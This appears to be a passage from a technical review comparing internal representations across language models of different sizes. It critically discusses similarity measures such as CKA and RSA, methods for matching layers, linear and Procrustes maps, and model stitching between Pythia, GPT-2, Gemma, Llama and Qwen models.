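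On 10,000 web sentences, the global score was about 0.53. The neighbourhood score was only about 0.10 at k = 50 and rose to 0.31 at k = 2000. Width is unlikely to explain the gap, because RSA has a chance level near zero and there was no search over layers.

The low local score exaggerates the disagreement. A pair counts if it is close in *either* model, so the selection includes many pairs that are close in one model and far apart in the other, which lowers the correlation. By a rough calculation, the score for very small neighbourhoods would be near −0.6 if the two models' distances were unrelated, so 0.10 reflects more agreement than it appears to. Wu and Khosla also tried weighting pairs smoothly, by the product of how close they are in each model. With this weighting, unrelated distances score about zero, and agreement was still weaker for nearby sentences. The direction of the result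 therefore looks sound, but the size of the gap depends on the weighting.

Gröger and colleagues measured how a score changes as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla measured how high two scores are for the same pairs of models. Suppose that, as models grow, agreement on neighbours rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while global agreement stays at 0.50. Only the neighbour score would change with size, but the global score would be higher throughout. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction between their result and the earlier one.

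Neighbour overlap depends only on which sentences are closest, while Wu and Khosla's score depends on how the distances between them rank. Two models could agree on a sentence's ten nearest neighbours but order them differently, so a low score on Wu and Khosla's measure is compatible with the finding that models share neighbours without sharing the distances to them.

Wu and Khosla did not find the same drop among sentences close in meaning. They built groups of 50 sentences that shared a meaning, task, topic or grammatical form, and computed ordinary RSA within each group. Agreement was 0.50 among paraphrases, 0.48 across unrelated sentences, and 0.33 among sentences that shared only their grammatical form. Models can therefore agree about some kinds of fine distinctions, and a score from one set of inputs may not hold for another.

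Most of this evidence comes from comparing models in different families. The 16 models include BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and only about five of the 120 possible pairs are two sizes of the same release, such as Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Wu and Khosla report averages over pairs without separating these out. Two sizes of one family might well agree better on close neighbours, but the reported averages can't show whether they do.

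### Comparing how activations affect the output

All the measures so far compare activations produced by the same inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares how changes to the activations affect what the model writes.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Murphy and Brostow computed the Jacobian from a chosen layer to the last one and averaged it over many texts and token positions to get a matrix J. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector u that converts the model's final activation into a score for that word. The vector v = Jᵀu is the direction at the chosen layer that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce the word at that position or later. The vectors v for all words make up the model's *J-space*.

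One study computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 1456 common words in each model's J-space, then compared the resulting tables across models with debiased CKA. Debiasing was essential because raw CKA on 1456 items would be about 0.76 even for white noise with widths of 4096 and 5120. That is nearly as high as the average debiased J-space score in the late layers of the trained models.

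The study covers 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth. Shuffling the words in one model reduced the score to 0.002. Some of the agreement comes from the output vectors u, which score 0.64 without the Jacobian. Replacing the trained layers with random ones while keeping the trained output vectors gave 0.57, so the trained layers also contribute to the agreement.

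Agreement also increased with model size. At 87% depth, the score rose by 0.052 for every tenfold increase in the average size of the two models (95% interval 0.022 to 0.087). Most of this rise occurred below about one billion parameters. Gemma 3 scored lower than the other families at every size. Neighbour overlap rose by 0.068 per tenfold increase in size.

Here a global measure grows with scale even though the scores are debiased and the depth is fixed. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. Murphy and Brostow compare effects on the output between language models, whereas the trend that vanished was in the similarity of activations between language and image models. The increase is also small and levels off at model sizes that are modest by current standards.

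Murphy and Brostow deliberately exclude pairs from the same family. Such models share training data, a tokenizer and a training recipe, any of which could make them agree, so they would be poor evidence for universal convergence. A comparison of sizes within one family is partly meant to measure the effect of these shared causes. The score of 0.78 comes from models in different families. One would expect two sizes of Pythia to match at least as well, but the study does not test this.

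### What a score cannot certify

Correcting a similarity score for chance does not show whether the models use what they share. Csiszárik and colleagues, for example, inserted a linear map into an image network and lowered CKA below 0.7 without hurting the network's accuracy. They had frozen the layers on both sides of the map, so the later layers could not adapt to the change. The map must have altered the activations mainly in ways that those layers ignored.

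They also saw CKA fall when they weren't trying to lower it. They joined two separately trained image networks with a linear map, which started as the best least-squares fit between the two sets of activations. Training the map to improve the combined network's answers moved it away from this closest match, and performance improved while CKA fell.

A perfect score can also mislead. If all the activations at one layer are rotated, their CKA with the original activations is still 1, but most rotations would ruin the output of the later layers, which were trained on the unrotated activations. A CKA of 1 therefore shows that a suitable rotation exists, but not which one it is. These experiments used image networks of the same architecture, but the argument about rotation also applies to two sizes of a language model.

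Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, look for the same gap in language models. They cite Davari and colleagues (2022) for the point that changes to a network can alter its CKA scores without altering its behaviour. They ran 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, with two models of about 70 billion parameters as a check on scale.

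They divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models encoding a problem alike and then working out their answers differently. The models were also more alike on hard problems, which most of them got wrong, than on easy ones (0.897 versus 0.830), except in mathematics, where the hard problems had the lower score.

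The raw CKA values may be misleading because the problem groups were small, with 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. White noise with widths of 2048 and 4096, which are typical of such models, would score above 0.9 on either group. Untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang attribute the higher score to shared architecture, but width bias could account for much of it. The finding that models are more similar on hard problems has better support, because neighbour overlap, which width barely affects, was also higher on those problems (0.645, against 0.584 on easy ones).

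Their most direct test used a probe instead of CKA. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness reached 66% accuracy on another model, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers. The models seem to share a little information about whether their answers are correct, but the information in those directions seems to have little effect on what they answer.

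Wu and Khosla's experiments on wording provide similar evidence. When one model read "The president advised the doctor" and the other read the sentence with the roles reversed, their agreement barely fell. Adding or removing a negation lowered the score much more, from 0.43 to 0.18. Even when both models read shuffled lists of made-up words, they scored 0.31. Some of the similarity between language models therefore remains when the meaning changes or is absent.

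As with the neighbourhood scores, these results mostly concern models from different families. Only ten of the 91 pairs in Usama and Chang's main comparison are models they classify as the same family, and they do not report those pairs separately. Two sizes of one family could reach answers in more similar ways, or they could differ because the larger one solves problems that the smaller one cannot. To find out, one has to pass activations from one size to the other and test whether the receiving model can use them.

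## Matching layers when the models differ in depth

Passing activations from one model to another requires choosing which layer to take them from and which layer to insert them into. If both models have the same number of layers, the usual choice is to pair layers with the same index. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and Pythia 410M has 24, so layer 6 of the small model could correspond to layer 6 of the large one (both come after the same number of updates), to layer 12 (both are halfway through) or to layer 18 (both have six layers left).

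A poor choice of which layers to compare can make two similar models look different. Trying every pair of layers and keeping the best score inflates the measured similarity. The larger model is also not always the deeper one. For example, Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, while Qwen2.5 7B has 28.

### Fixed rules

The most common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, state it for predicting the activations of a target model with L_t layers from those of a source model with L_s layers. The rule pairs target layer l with source layer l × L_s / L_t, rounded down. An alternative, the terminal rule, pairs layers by their distance from the output, so the last layer of one model matches the last layer of the other.

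The table applies both rules to a 12-layer target and a 24-layer source, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer of the 12-layer model | Partner by relative depth | Partner counting back from the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 9 | 18 | 21 |
| 11 | 22 | 23 |

Matching by relative depth from 24 layers to 12 skips every odd layer of the deep model, including its last. From 12 layers to 24, it pairs each shallow layer with two deep ones, so layer 6 is the partner of both 12 and 13. The terminal rule leaves out the first half of the deep model, and it can't be used from shallow to deep because the first 12 target layers would have no partner.

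Matching by relative depth assumes that a deeper model spreads the same stages over more layers, while the terminal rule assumes that the two models finish in the same way and that the extra layers come at the start.

### Choosing layers by similarity

One can match layers empirically by computing a similarity score such as CKA for every pair of layers across the two models and giving each layer its best match. For language models this often fails because CKA saturates in the middle layers, as it did in the Qwen3 comparison by Yang and colleagues. Because each layer is matched independently, some layers can also end up with many partners and others with none, and the result can depend on which model's layers are matched to the other's.

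Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers at once. They first compute a cost for each pair of layers by matching their individual coordinates with Khosla and Williams's transport method. They then match the layers, also by transport, giving each layer a weight of 1/L in one model and 1/M in the other, where L and M are the models' layer counts. If the models have 12 and 24 layers, each layer of the shallower model has enough weight to cover exactly two layers of the deeper one. The method doesn't require the layers to match in order.

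They tested this on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, using activations averaged over the tokens of 2552 prompts. The plans were strongly diagonal, with early layers matching early layers and late layers matching late ones. A single layer of the shallower model often spread its weight over several consecutive layers of the deeper one. Some spreading is unavoidable, because a layer with a weight of 1/16 can't send all of it to a layer that accepts only 1/28. But the constraints don't require the matched layers to be consecutive or in order, so that pattern is informative.

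The reconstruction scores are less convincing. Shah and Khosla used each plan to predict one model's activations from the other's on held-out prompts, and measured the correlation with the real ones. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the correlation was 0.558 with the full plan, 0.505 when each layer used only its best match, and 0.510 when they shuffled the plan so that layers received one another's partners. For Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, the corresponding figures were 0.510, 0.477 and 0.494. In both families, a blend of the wrong layers predicted slightly better than the single best layer. Blending probably helps by averaging out noise, whichever layers are blended, so only the full plan's gain of 0.02 to 0.05 over the shuffled plan is evidence for the correspondence.

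### Learning the correspondence

Sudakov and colleagues propose MATCHA, a method that jointly learns a layer map, which matches layers across the models, and a feature map between their activation spaces.

The layer map uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers decide how much each token should draw on the others, but applies it to layers. Each target layer ℓ has a *query* q_ℓ, a vector learned in training and then fixed. Each source layer j has a *key* k_j, which is its activation x_j on the current prompt multiplied by a learned matrix. The score for the pair is their dot product divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. A softmax then turns the scores for each target layer into positive weights that add up to 1:

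α_ℓj = exp(q_ℓ · k_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q_ℓ · k_i / √d)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source layers become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights form a table with one row per target layer and one column per source layer, which shows how the layers correspond. Because the keys depend on the prompt, the table does too. The queries can't depend on the target's activations because the method has to predict them.

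The feature map takes the weighted sum of source activations, multiplies it by a matrix W to reach the target's width, and adds a correction from a small two-layer network:

z_ℓ = (Σⱼ α_ℓj x_j) W, prediction = z_ℓ + FF(z_ℓ)

All layers share the same W and FF. Training minimises the squared error over all target layers, after rescaling each layer so that layers with large activations don't dominate.

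Sudakov and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 1B, 3B and 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B. They used about a thousand prompts from LIMA, a small and varied instruction dataset, and kept only the activations at each prompt's last token. On 300 test prompts, they measured recall, the fraction of predictions that were closer to the target model's real activations for the same prompt than to those for any other prompt. Random guessing would give a recall of about 0.003.

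The paper's "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger" groups sort model pairs by number of layers, not parameters, so Qwen2.5 3B counts as bigger than Qwen2.5 7B. The table below names the groups by depth. All four methods use the same kind of feature map and differ only in how they choose layers.

| Layer map | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Deeper to shallower (18 pairs) | Shallower to deeper (18 pairs) |
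|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Counting back from the output | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

MATCHA had the highest recall in every group, and its lead over relative depth was widest when matching layers from shallower to deeper models. Probes and steering vectors also transferred better on average with MATCHA. A version of Shah and Khosla's transport method had a recall of only 0.03 to 0.04, probably because it matches individual coordinates, which are largely arbitrary in the residual stream.

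Choosing layers by CKA did worse than choosing them by relative depth in every group, as we would expect if CKA saturates. If a target layer has a CKA near 1 with every middle layer of the source, the scores don't distinguish those layers, and the layer map weights them almost equally. The next target layer gets almost the same blend. Since the feature map is shared and has no other information about which layer it is predicting, it gives nearly the same prediction for both.

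The softmax may have made this worse. CKA scores lie between 0 and 1, so without rescaling, no source layer can get more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. With 28 source layers, one that scored 1 while all the others scored 0 would get only 9% of the weight. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using CKA than against CKA itself, although taking only the best-scoring layer would still be affected by saturation.

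### Pairs within one family

Only 12 of the 42 pairs are two sizes of Llama or two sizes of Qwen. Relative depth works better for them, with an average recall of 0.83 versus 0.68 for pairs from different families. Sudakov and colleagues found MATCHA's largest gains between families, and suggest that a simple fixed rule may be enough within a family.

The reconstruction errors on the validation prompts show when it is enough. Errors are comparable only between rows with the same target model.

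| Source and target | Layers | CKA | Relative depth | MATCHA | MATCHA's reduction from relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 16 to 28 | 0.273 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 20% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 16 to 32 | 0.257 | 0.202 | 0.145 | 28% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 28 to 32 | 0.259 | 0.147 | 0.132 | 11% |
| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 28 to 36 | 0.093 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 27% |
| Qwen 7B to 3B | 28 to 36 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 33% |
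| Qwen 1.5B to 7B | 28 to 28 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 2% |
| Qwen 7B to 1.5B | 28 to 28 | 0.103 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 4% |
| Qwen 3B to 1.5B | 36 to 28 | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 4% |
| Qwen 3B to 7B | 36 to 28 | 0.132 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 4% |
| Llama 3B to 1B | 28 to 16 | 0.232 | 0.122 | 0.114 | 6% |
| Llama 8B to 1B | 32 to 16 | 0.226 | 0.123 | 0.115 | 7% |
| Llama 8B to 3B | 32 to 28 | 0.270 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 1% |

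When the target model is deeper, MATCHA reduces the error by 11 to 33%. Otherwise it reduces the error by at most 7%, and even that may be partly luck. Sudakov and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for MATCHA and only six for relative depth, then kept the best of each on these same prompts. Depth matters more than size here. The largest improvement is from Qwen 7B to Qwen 3B, which has fewer parameters but more layers.

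A likely reason is that matching by relative depth reuses source layers when the target model is deeper. From Llama 1B to 8B, each source layer is matched to two target layers, and the shared feature map must give both the same prediction, apart from the final rescaling. MATCHA can avoid this by giving each target layer its own blend of source layers. Another way is to fit a separate regression for each pair of layers, as the earlier method Command-V does at the same relative depth. From Llama 1B to 3B, Command-V's recall was 0.904, compared with 0.783 for relative depth with a shared map. Matching by relative depth may therefore work even for deeper targets, as long as each layer has its own map.

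Within a family, the terminal rule is hard to reject because neighbouring layers have such similar activations that a moderate shift adds little error. From Qwen 3B to Qwen 1.5B, the rule discards the first eight of the source's 36 layers, yet its error is almost identical to that of relative depth (0.0345 and 0.0346). From Llama 3B to Llama 1B, where it discards twelve of 28, its error is 18% higher than that of relative depth.

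### One partner or several

MATCHA's learned weight tables are roughly monotone, meaning that later target layers put their weight on later source layers. Most of the weight lies near the relative-depth line, with a bulge around the middle when the depths differ. Each target layer combines a band of neighbouring source layers. The tables are less clear for pairs that include Gemma.

To test whether the bands matter, Sudakov and colleagues kept only the k largest weights in each row of the table. Recall fell substantially with a single source layer, and the full table beat every shortened one. This probably exaggerates the need for several layers, because they shortened the tables after training and the feature map had been fitted to blended input. MATCHA also has another reason to blend, because target layers share a feature map and only the blend differs between them. The bands improve prediction,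 but this doesn't establish that the source model performs one target layer's computation across several of its own layers.

The correspondence between layers may also vary with the prompt. When Sudakov and colleagues trained a single table of weights for all prompts, average recall over the 42 pairs was 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 for relative depth. Learning a fixed correspondence therefore did not improve recall, and MATCHA's advantage depended on letting the weights vary. But when they trained MATCHA normally and then replaced its weights with their average over a set of validation prompts, recall on the six Llama pairs stayed between 0.85 and 0.95. For those models, a fixed correspondence seems to be good enough once training is over. After the same replacement, results for three of the six Qwen pairs varied widely between training runs.

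### New computations or the same ones stretched out

If layers match by relative depth, a deeper model might be doing the same computation as a shallower one, but in smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For each pairing of a small-model layer with a large-model layer, they fitted a linear map from the first to the second and measured the prediction error relative to the size of the activation. The test requires a shared tokenizer. It also works best on models trained independently, because a model trained to imitate another would resemble it anyway.

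They reasoned that if the extra layers performed new computations, no layer of the small model would predict them well, and the number of predictable layers in the large model would be close to 28. Instead, they found a clear diagonal pattern, in which each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the small model's layer at about the same relative depth. They concluded that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one.

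Their experiments within single models suggest the same thing. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the predictions for later tokens, which suggests that those layers mostly refine the current prediction. Harder mathematics problems and questions that needed more reasoning steps didn't make the model rely on later layers either. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more of their depth for later steps, so the architecture doesn't prevent it.

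The diagonal is good evidence that the two models compute things in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new. It shows the best match for each layer, even if that match is poor. The residual stream also carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so a map can predict most of an activation while missing what the latest layer added. And because the error is relative to the whole activation, a few very large coordinates can dominate it. A small update that the 14B model needs to solve a problem, and that the 1.5B model never computes, would therefore barely affect the error.

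## Linear maps from one model's activations to the other's

The simplest way to relate a layer in one model to a layer in the other is to fit a matrix that predicts one layer's activations from the other's. A CKA of 1 shows only that a suitable rotation exists, while fitting produces a map that researchers can test on new inputs or use to pass activations between the models.

### Rotations, ridge maps and stitches

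To predict the large model's activations Y from the small model's activations X, we look for a matrix A and a constant vector b that bring XA + b close to Y. To predict the small model's activations from the large model's, we swap X and Y.

A *Procrustes map* restricts A to rotations and reflections, often with one overall scale factor. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) credits the standard solution to Schönemann (1966):

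1. Subtract each column's mean from X and Y.
2. Compute XᵀY, whose entries are, up to a constant, the covariances between the small model's coordinates and the large model's.
3. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values.
4. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ.

The squared error of a rotation R is ‖XR‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the first two terms are fixed and the best R maximizes tr(RᵀXᵀY). The maximum is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, and R = UVᵀ attains it.

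*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths as a requirement of the method, but UVᵀ exists for any two widths, and Murphy and Brostow use it between models of different width. Mapping from 1024 coordinates to 2048 places the small model's space inside the large one without distortion. Mapping from 2048 to 1024 discards 1024 directions and rotates the rest, so the length of the result depends on which directions R keeps. The formula then no longer guarantees the smallest error, but it still gives the best rotation onto the small model's activations padded with zeros.

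A *ridge map* allows any matrix A but penalises large entries. It minimises ‖XA − Y‖²_F + γ‖A‖²_F, and the solution for centred data is

A = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty γ shrinks the contribution of directions in which the source activations vary little, which are the easiest to overfit. A ridge map assumes only that each target coordinate is roughly a weighted sum of the source coordinates, whereas a Procrustes map assumes that the two models place the inputs at the same distances and angles. For the rectangle stretched tenfold along one side in the first section, a linear map has no error, while the best rotation with an overall scale explains only 38% of the variance.

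An affine *stitch* has the same form, XA + b, but researchers judge it by the receiving model's output. They run the first layers of one model, apply the map, and run the later layers of the other model on the result. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another.

### Scoring a map

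The usual score for a map is R² on inputs that played no part in fitting it:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here yᵢ is the target model's real activation for input i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average activation. A perfect map scores 1, a map that always predicts the average scores 0, and a map that does worse than that scores below 0.

These maps have so many parameters that they need to be tested on new inputs. Suppose we fit an ordinary least-squares map from 2048 coordinates on 8000 inputs, after shuffling how the two models' activations are paired so that there is nothing to learn. The map would appear to explain about 26% of the variance on those inputs, but on new ones it would do worse than guessing the average. Unlike CKA, held-out R² therefore doesn't rise with width when the models are unrelated.

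Like CKA, this score gives more weight to high-variance directions. If one of 1024 coordinates has fifty times the standard deviation of each of the others, it accounts for 71% of the total variance, so a map can score 0.71 by predicting only that coordinate. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that the largest activations grow with model size in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, so the problem could be worse for larger target models. A huge value that stays the same for every token doesn't cause this problem, because b absorbs it.

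Unlike CKA, R² depends on the direction of the map. In the three-input example from the section on CKA, with activations 1, 0 and −1 in the small model and (1, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1) in the large one, R² is 1 from large to small but only 0.25 from small to large. The small model's activations match the large model's first coordinate, whose squared values sum to 2, but are uncorrelated with the second, whose squared values sum to 6. A Procrustes map gets the same two scores. Allowing the map to stretch the activations doesn't raise the lower score because the small model lacks most of what the large one represents.

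The linear map from one model's activations to the other's is generally not the inverse of the map back. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit the two maps separately by ridge regression and note that no inverse exists when the models' widths differ. Even when the widths are equal, the fitted maps generally aren't inverses, because regression shrinks predictions towards the average. For example, if two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction multiplies by 0.9 in each direction, so mapping a value to the other model and back returns only 81% of it.

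### From Pythia 1.4B to 410M

Yenugula also predicted the 410M model's activations from the 1.4B model's at each layer of his Pythia pair. He pooled each 128-token sequence into one activation, then fitted the maps on about 8000 sequences and tested them on 2000. Averaged over the layers, held-out R² was 0.844 for the ridge map and 0.717 for Procrustes with one overall scale.

Both scores dip at layers 3 to 5. Yenugula notes that these layers are also distinct under CKA, but the block of near-identical CKA scores begins at about layer 4, so the two patterns only partly overlap.

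The rotation explains 85% as much variance as the unrestricted map. Yenugula therefore describes most of the relation as a change of basis, and the remaining gap of about 0.13 as reshaping that no rotation can do. Unlike the unrestricted map, the rotation can't stretch some directions more than others. The gap isn't simply due to the rotation having fewer free parameters, since requiring the columns of a 2048-by-1024 matrix to be perpendicular and of equal length only reduces the number from about 2.1 million to about 1.6 million.

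Work on other models suggests what the stretching consists of. Murphy and Brostow fitted maps between the J-spaces of 17 language models from different families. They fitted each map on 6000 words, then steered the receiving model with the mapped vectors of 300 other words. They compared the side effects of this steering on other words with the side effects of steering with the model's own vectors. At mid-depth, the two correlated at 0.78 for a rotation and 0.85 for a ridge map. A third map rescaled the source so that every direction had equal variance, rotated it, and then rescaled it to match the target's variances. Its correlation was 0.84, nearly as high as the ridge map's. The models in that study therefore seem to have corresponding directions with different variances. The same might be true of the two Pythia models, but nobody has fitted this third map to them.

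The ridge map may not be the more faithful one, even though its R² is higher. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared maps between models that had each learned a different language. Affine maps had a lower average squared error than rotations (0.439 against 0.689) for all 36 pairs of models. But rotations were better at picking out the matching activation from a pool of candidates, with 88.7% accuracy on the standard pool. According to the paper, an affine map lowers its error by rescaling the axes unevenly, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on.

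The difference in size between the models may cause some of the stretching. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Csiszárik and colleagues found that rotations aligned the later layers of convolutional networks as accurately as general linear maps did when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The comparison is loose, though, because image networks differ from language models in many other ways.

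### Is it the same space up to rotation?

The training objective alone gives no reason to expect the map between two models to be a rotation. If we multiply the final activations by any invertible matrix M and the vocabulary vectors u by (Mᵀ)⁻¹, every token's score stays the same. Two models could therefore make identical predictions while their activations differ by an arbitrary stretch.

Normalisation, such as RMSNorm, narrows this freedom within each model. Murphy and Brostow prove that the layer after it can compensate for a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation with one overall scale, so the angles between a model's activations are not arbitrary. But this doesn't force two models to have the same angles. Replacing the normalisation in a small vision model with a function that acts on each coordinate separately didn't make rotations do worse relative to ridge maps. Murphy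 and Brostow conjecture that the agreement comes from the data, because models that learn the same relations among concepts should arrange them at similar angles. If they do, a rotation must fit well, because *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that an orthogonal map can closely align two sets of vectors with approximately equal dot products.

For Pythia, an R² of 0.717 supports "the same space up to rotation" only loosely, and only for the 410M model's space. It means that some 1024-dimensional subspace of the 1.4B model's activations has roughly the same geometry as the 410M model's activations. Yenugula fitted the maps only from large to small, so we can't tell from the scores what the other 1024 dimensions contain.

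Pooling may also inflate R², because averaging over a sequence removes much of the variation specific to single tokens. Suppose the topic of the sequence accounts for 10% of the variance in each token's activation, and the map predicts that part perfectly. The other 90% is unpredictable and independent from token to token. The map's R² would then be 0.10 on single tokens but 0.93 on averages of 128 tokens. Real tokens in a sequence aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

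The fit is also far from exact, since even the ridge map leaves 16% of the variance unexplained. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem implies that individual axes must match if the maps at successive layers are exact, so it doesn't show that single neurons correspond in these two models.

### Stitching a small model to a large one

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between two sizes in three families, on single tokens and in both directions. They then measured how well the combined models predicted text. For a small model's activation x and the large model's activation y on the same token, they trained two maps together:

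up(x) = xP↑ + b↑, down(y) = yP↓ + b↓

The training loss has four terms, where MSE is the mean squared error:

L = MSE(up(x), y) + MSE(down(y), x) + α·MSE(down(up(x)), x) + α·MSE(up(down(y)), y)

The first two terms penalize each map's error in predicting the other model's activations. The last two are an *inversion penalty*, which pushes the maps toward being inverses of each other and counteracts the shrinkage of separately fitted regressions. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty made the stitched models more accurate, and they chose α = 1 after trying several values.

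They chose a layer in the small model and paired it with the large model's most correlated layer. They trained the maps on 180,000 samples of web text, leaving out special tokens. Neither model's weights changed. The loss didn't involve predicting tokens, which would have required running the later layers of both models at every step and taken much more compute.

The table gives the average loss on held-out text, where lower is better. "Small to large" means that the small model's early layers pass their activations to the large model's later layers. In the last two columns, the activations go to the other model and back, and the model that started the computation finishes it.

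| Models (layer) | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small | Small, large, small | Large, small, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3), 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (+<1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small (6), medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (+<1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B (20), 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (+<1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

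The percentages come from Chen and colleagues. They match the losses to within rounding when each loss is compared with the loss of the model that finishes the computation. For the first stitch, 3.99/3.14 is 1.27.

Percentage increases in loss understate the damage, because the loss is a logarithm. Its exponential, the *perplexity*, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. An increase in loss from 3.14 to 3.99 multiplies perplexity by 2.3, and Gemma's increase from 2.36 to 3.28 multiplies it by 2.5. The one-way stitch that raises perplexity least, from Gemma 9B down to 2B, multiplies it by 1.23.

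Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' predictions as close to those of the original models. That description is fair for GPT-2 but overstates the similarity for the other two upward stitches. In all six one-way cases, the small model alone predicts text at least slightly better than the stitched model. Still, the losses are far lower than they would be if the maps had failed, so a single affine map must preserve much of the information the receiving layers use.

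### Why the smaller model is the bottleneck

Chen and colleagues observe that the weaker model consistently limits the stitched model's performance. When the small model goes first, its activation contains only the information its early layers have computed, and the large model's later layers can't recover the rest. When the large model goes first, the map has to compress its activation to the small model's width, and the small model's later layers are less able to turn the result into a prediction.

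The round trips help separate the effect of width from that of content. Mapping Pythia 160M's activations down to 512 dimensions and back up to 768 raises the loss by 0.15. Applying the same upward map to the 70M model's activations gives a loss 0.85 above that of the 160M model. This means 512 dimensions can hold most of the information the larger model uses, and the main shortfall is in the content of the 70M model's activations. The corresponding increases are 0.04 and 0.31 for GPT-2, and 0.30 and 0.92 for Gemma.

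Kotama and colleagues saw a similar limit even when they joined a recurrent language model to a transformer with the same width, depth and tokenizer. No combination matched the accuracy of the stronger original model on multiple-choice questions.

If missing content were the only problem, an upward stitch should do about as well as the small model alone. The GPT-2 stitch does, with a loss of 3.08 against 3.07, but the Pythia and Gemma stitches do worse. This may be partly because the maps minimise squared error in the activations, which gives errors that don't affect the next layers as much weight as errors that do. In Csiszárik and colleagues' image networks, training the map on the combined network's answers improved performance. The best affine stitches between these language models could therefore have lower losses than those in the table.

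The round trip that starts from the small model is almost lossless, but this is weak evidence of similarity. A map from 512 dimensions to 768 can preserve all the information, and a second map can recover it exactly. Appending 256 zeros and then deleting them would give a lossless round trip even if the two models had nothing in common. The inversion penalty also directly rewards this result during training.

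The round trip from the large model can't be perfect, because it preserves at most 512 of the 768 dimensions. It is nearly lossless for GPT-2 because the directions it drops have little influence on the model's predictions. But in the three-input example, it would lose the large model's second coordinate, which carries three quarters of the variance.

### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason to expect affine maps between sizes. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, there is a layer in each such that an affine map approximately turns one model's activations into the other's. The argument for it has three premises:

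1. There is a universal set of features, each a vector in a shared space with more dimensions than either model has.
2. Each model's own features are a linear projection of the universal ones into its smaller space, possibly numbered in a different order.
3. On any given input, both models activate the same features with the same strengths.

Let z be the sum of the universal feature vectors, weighted by their strengths on some input. Ignoring constant shifts, the small model's activation is Pz and the large model's is Qz, where P and Q are the two projections. Bello and colleagues map the small model's activations to the large model's with QP⁺, where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that discards information. P⁺ takes the small model's activation back into the universal space, and Q projects the result into the large model's space.

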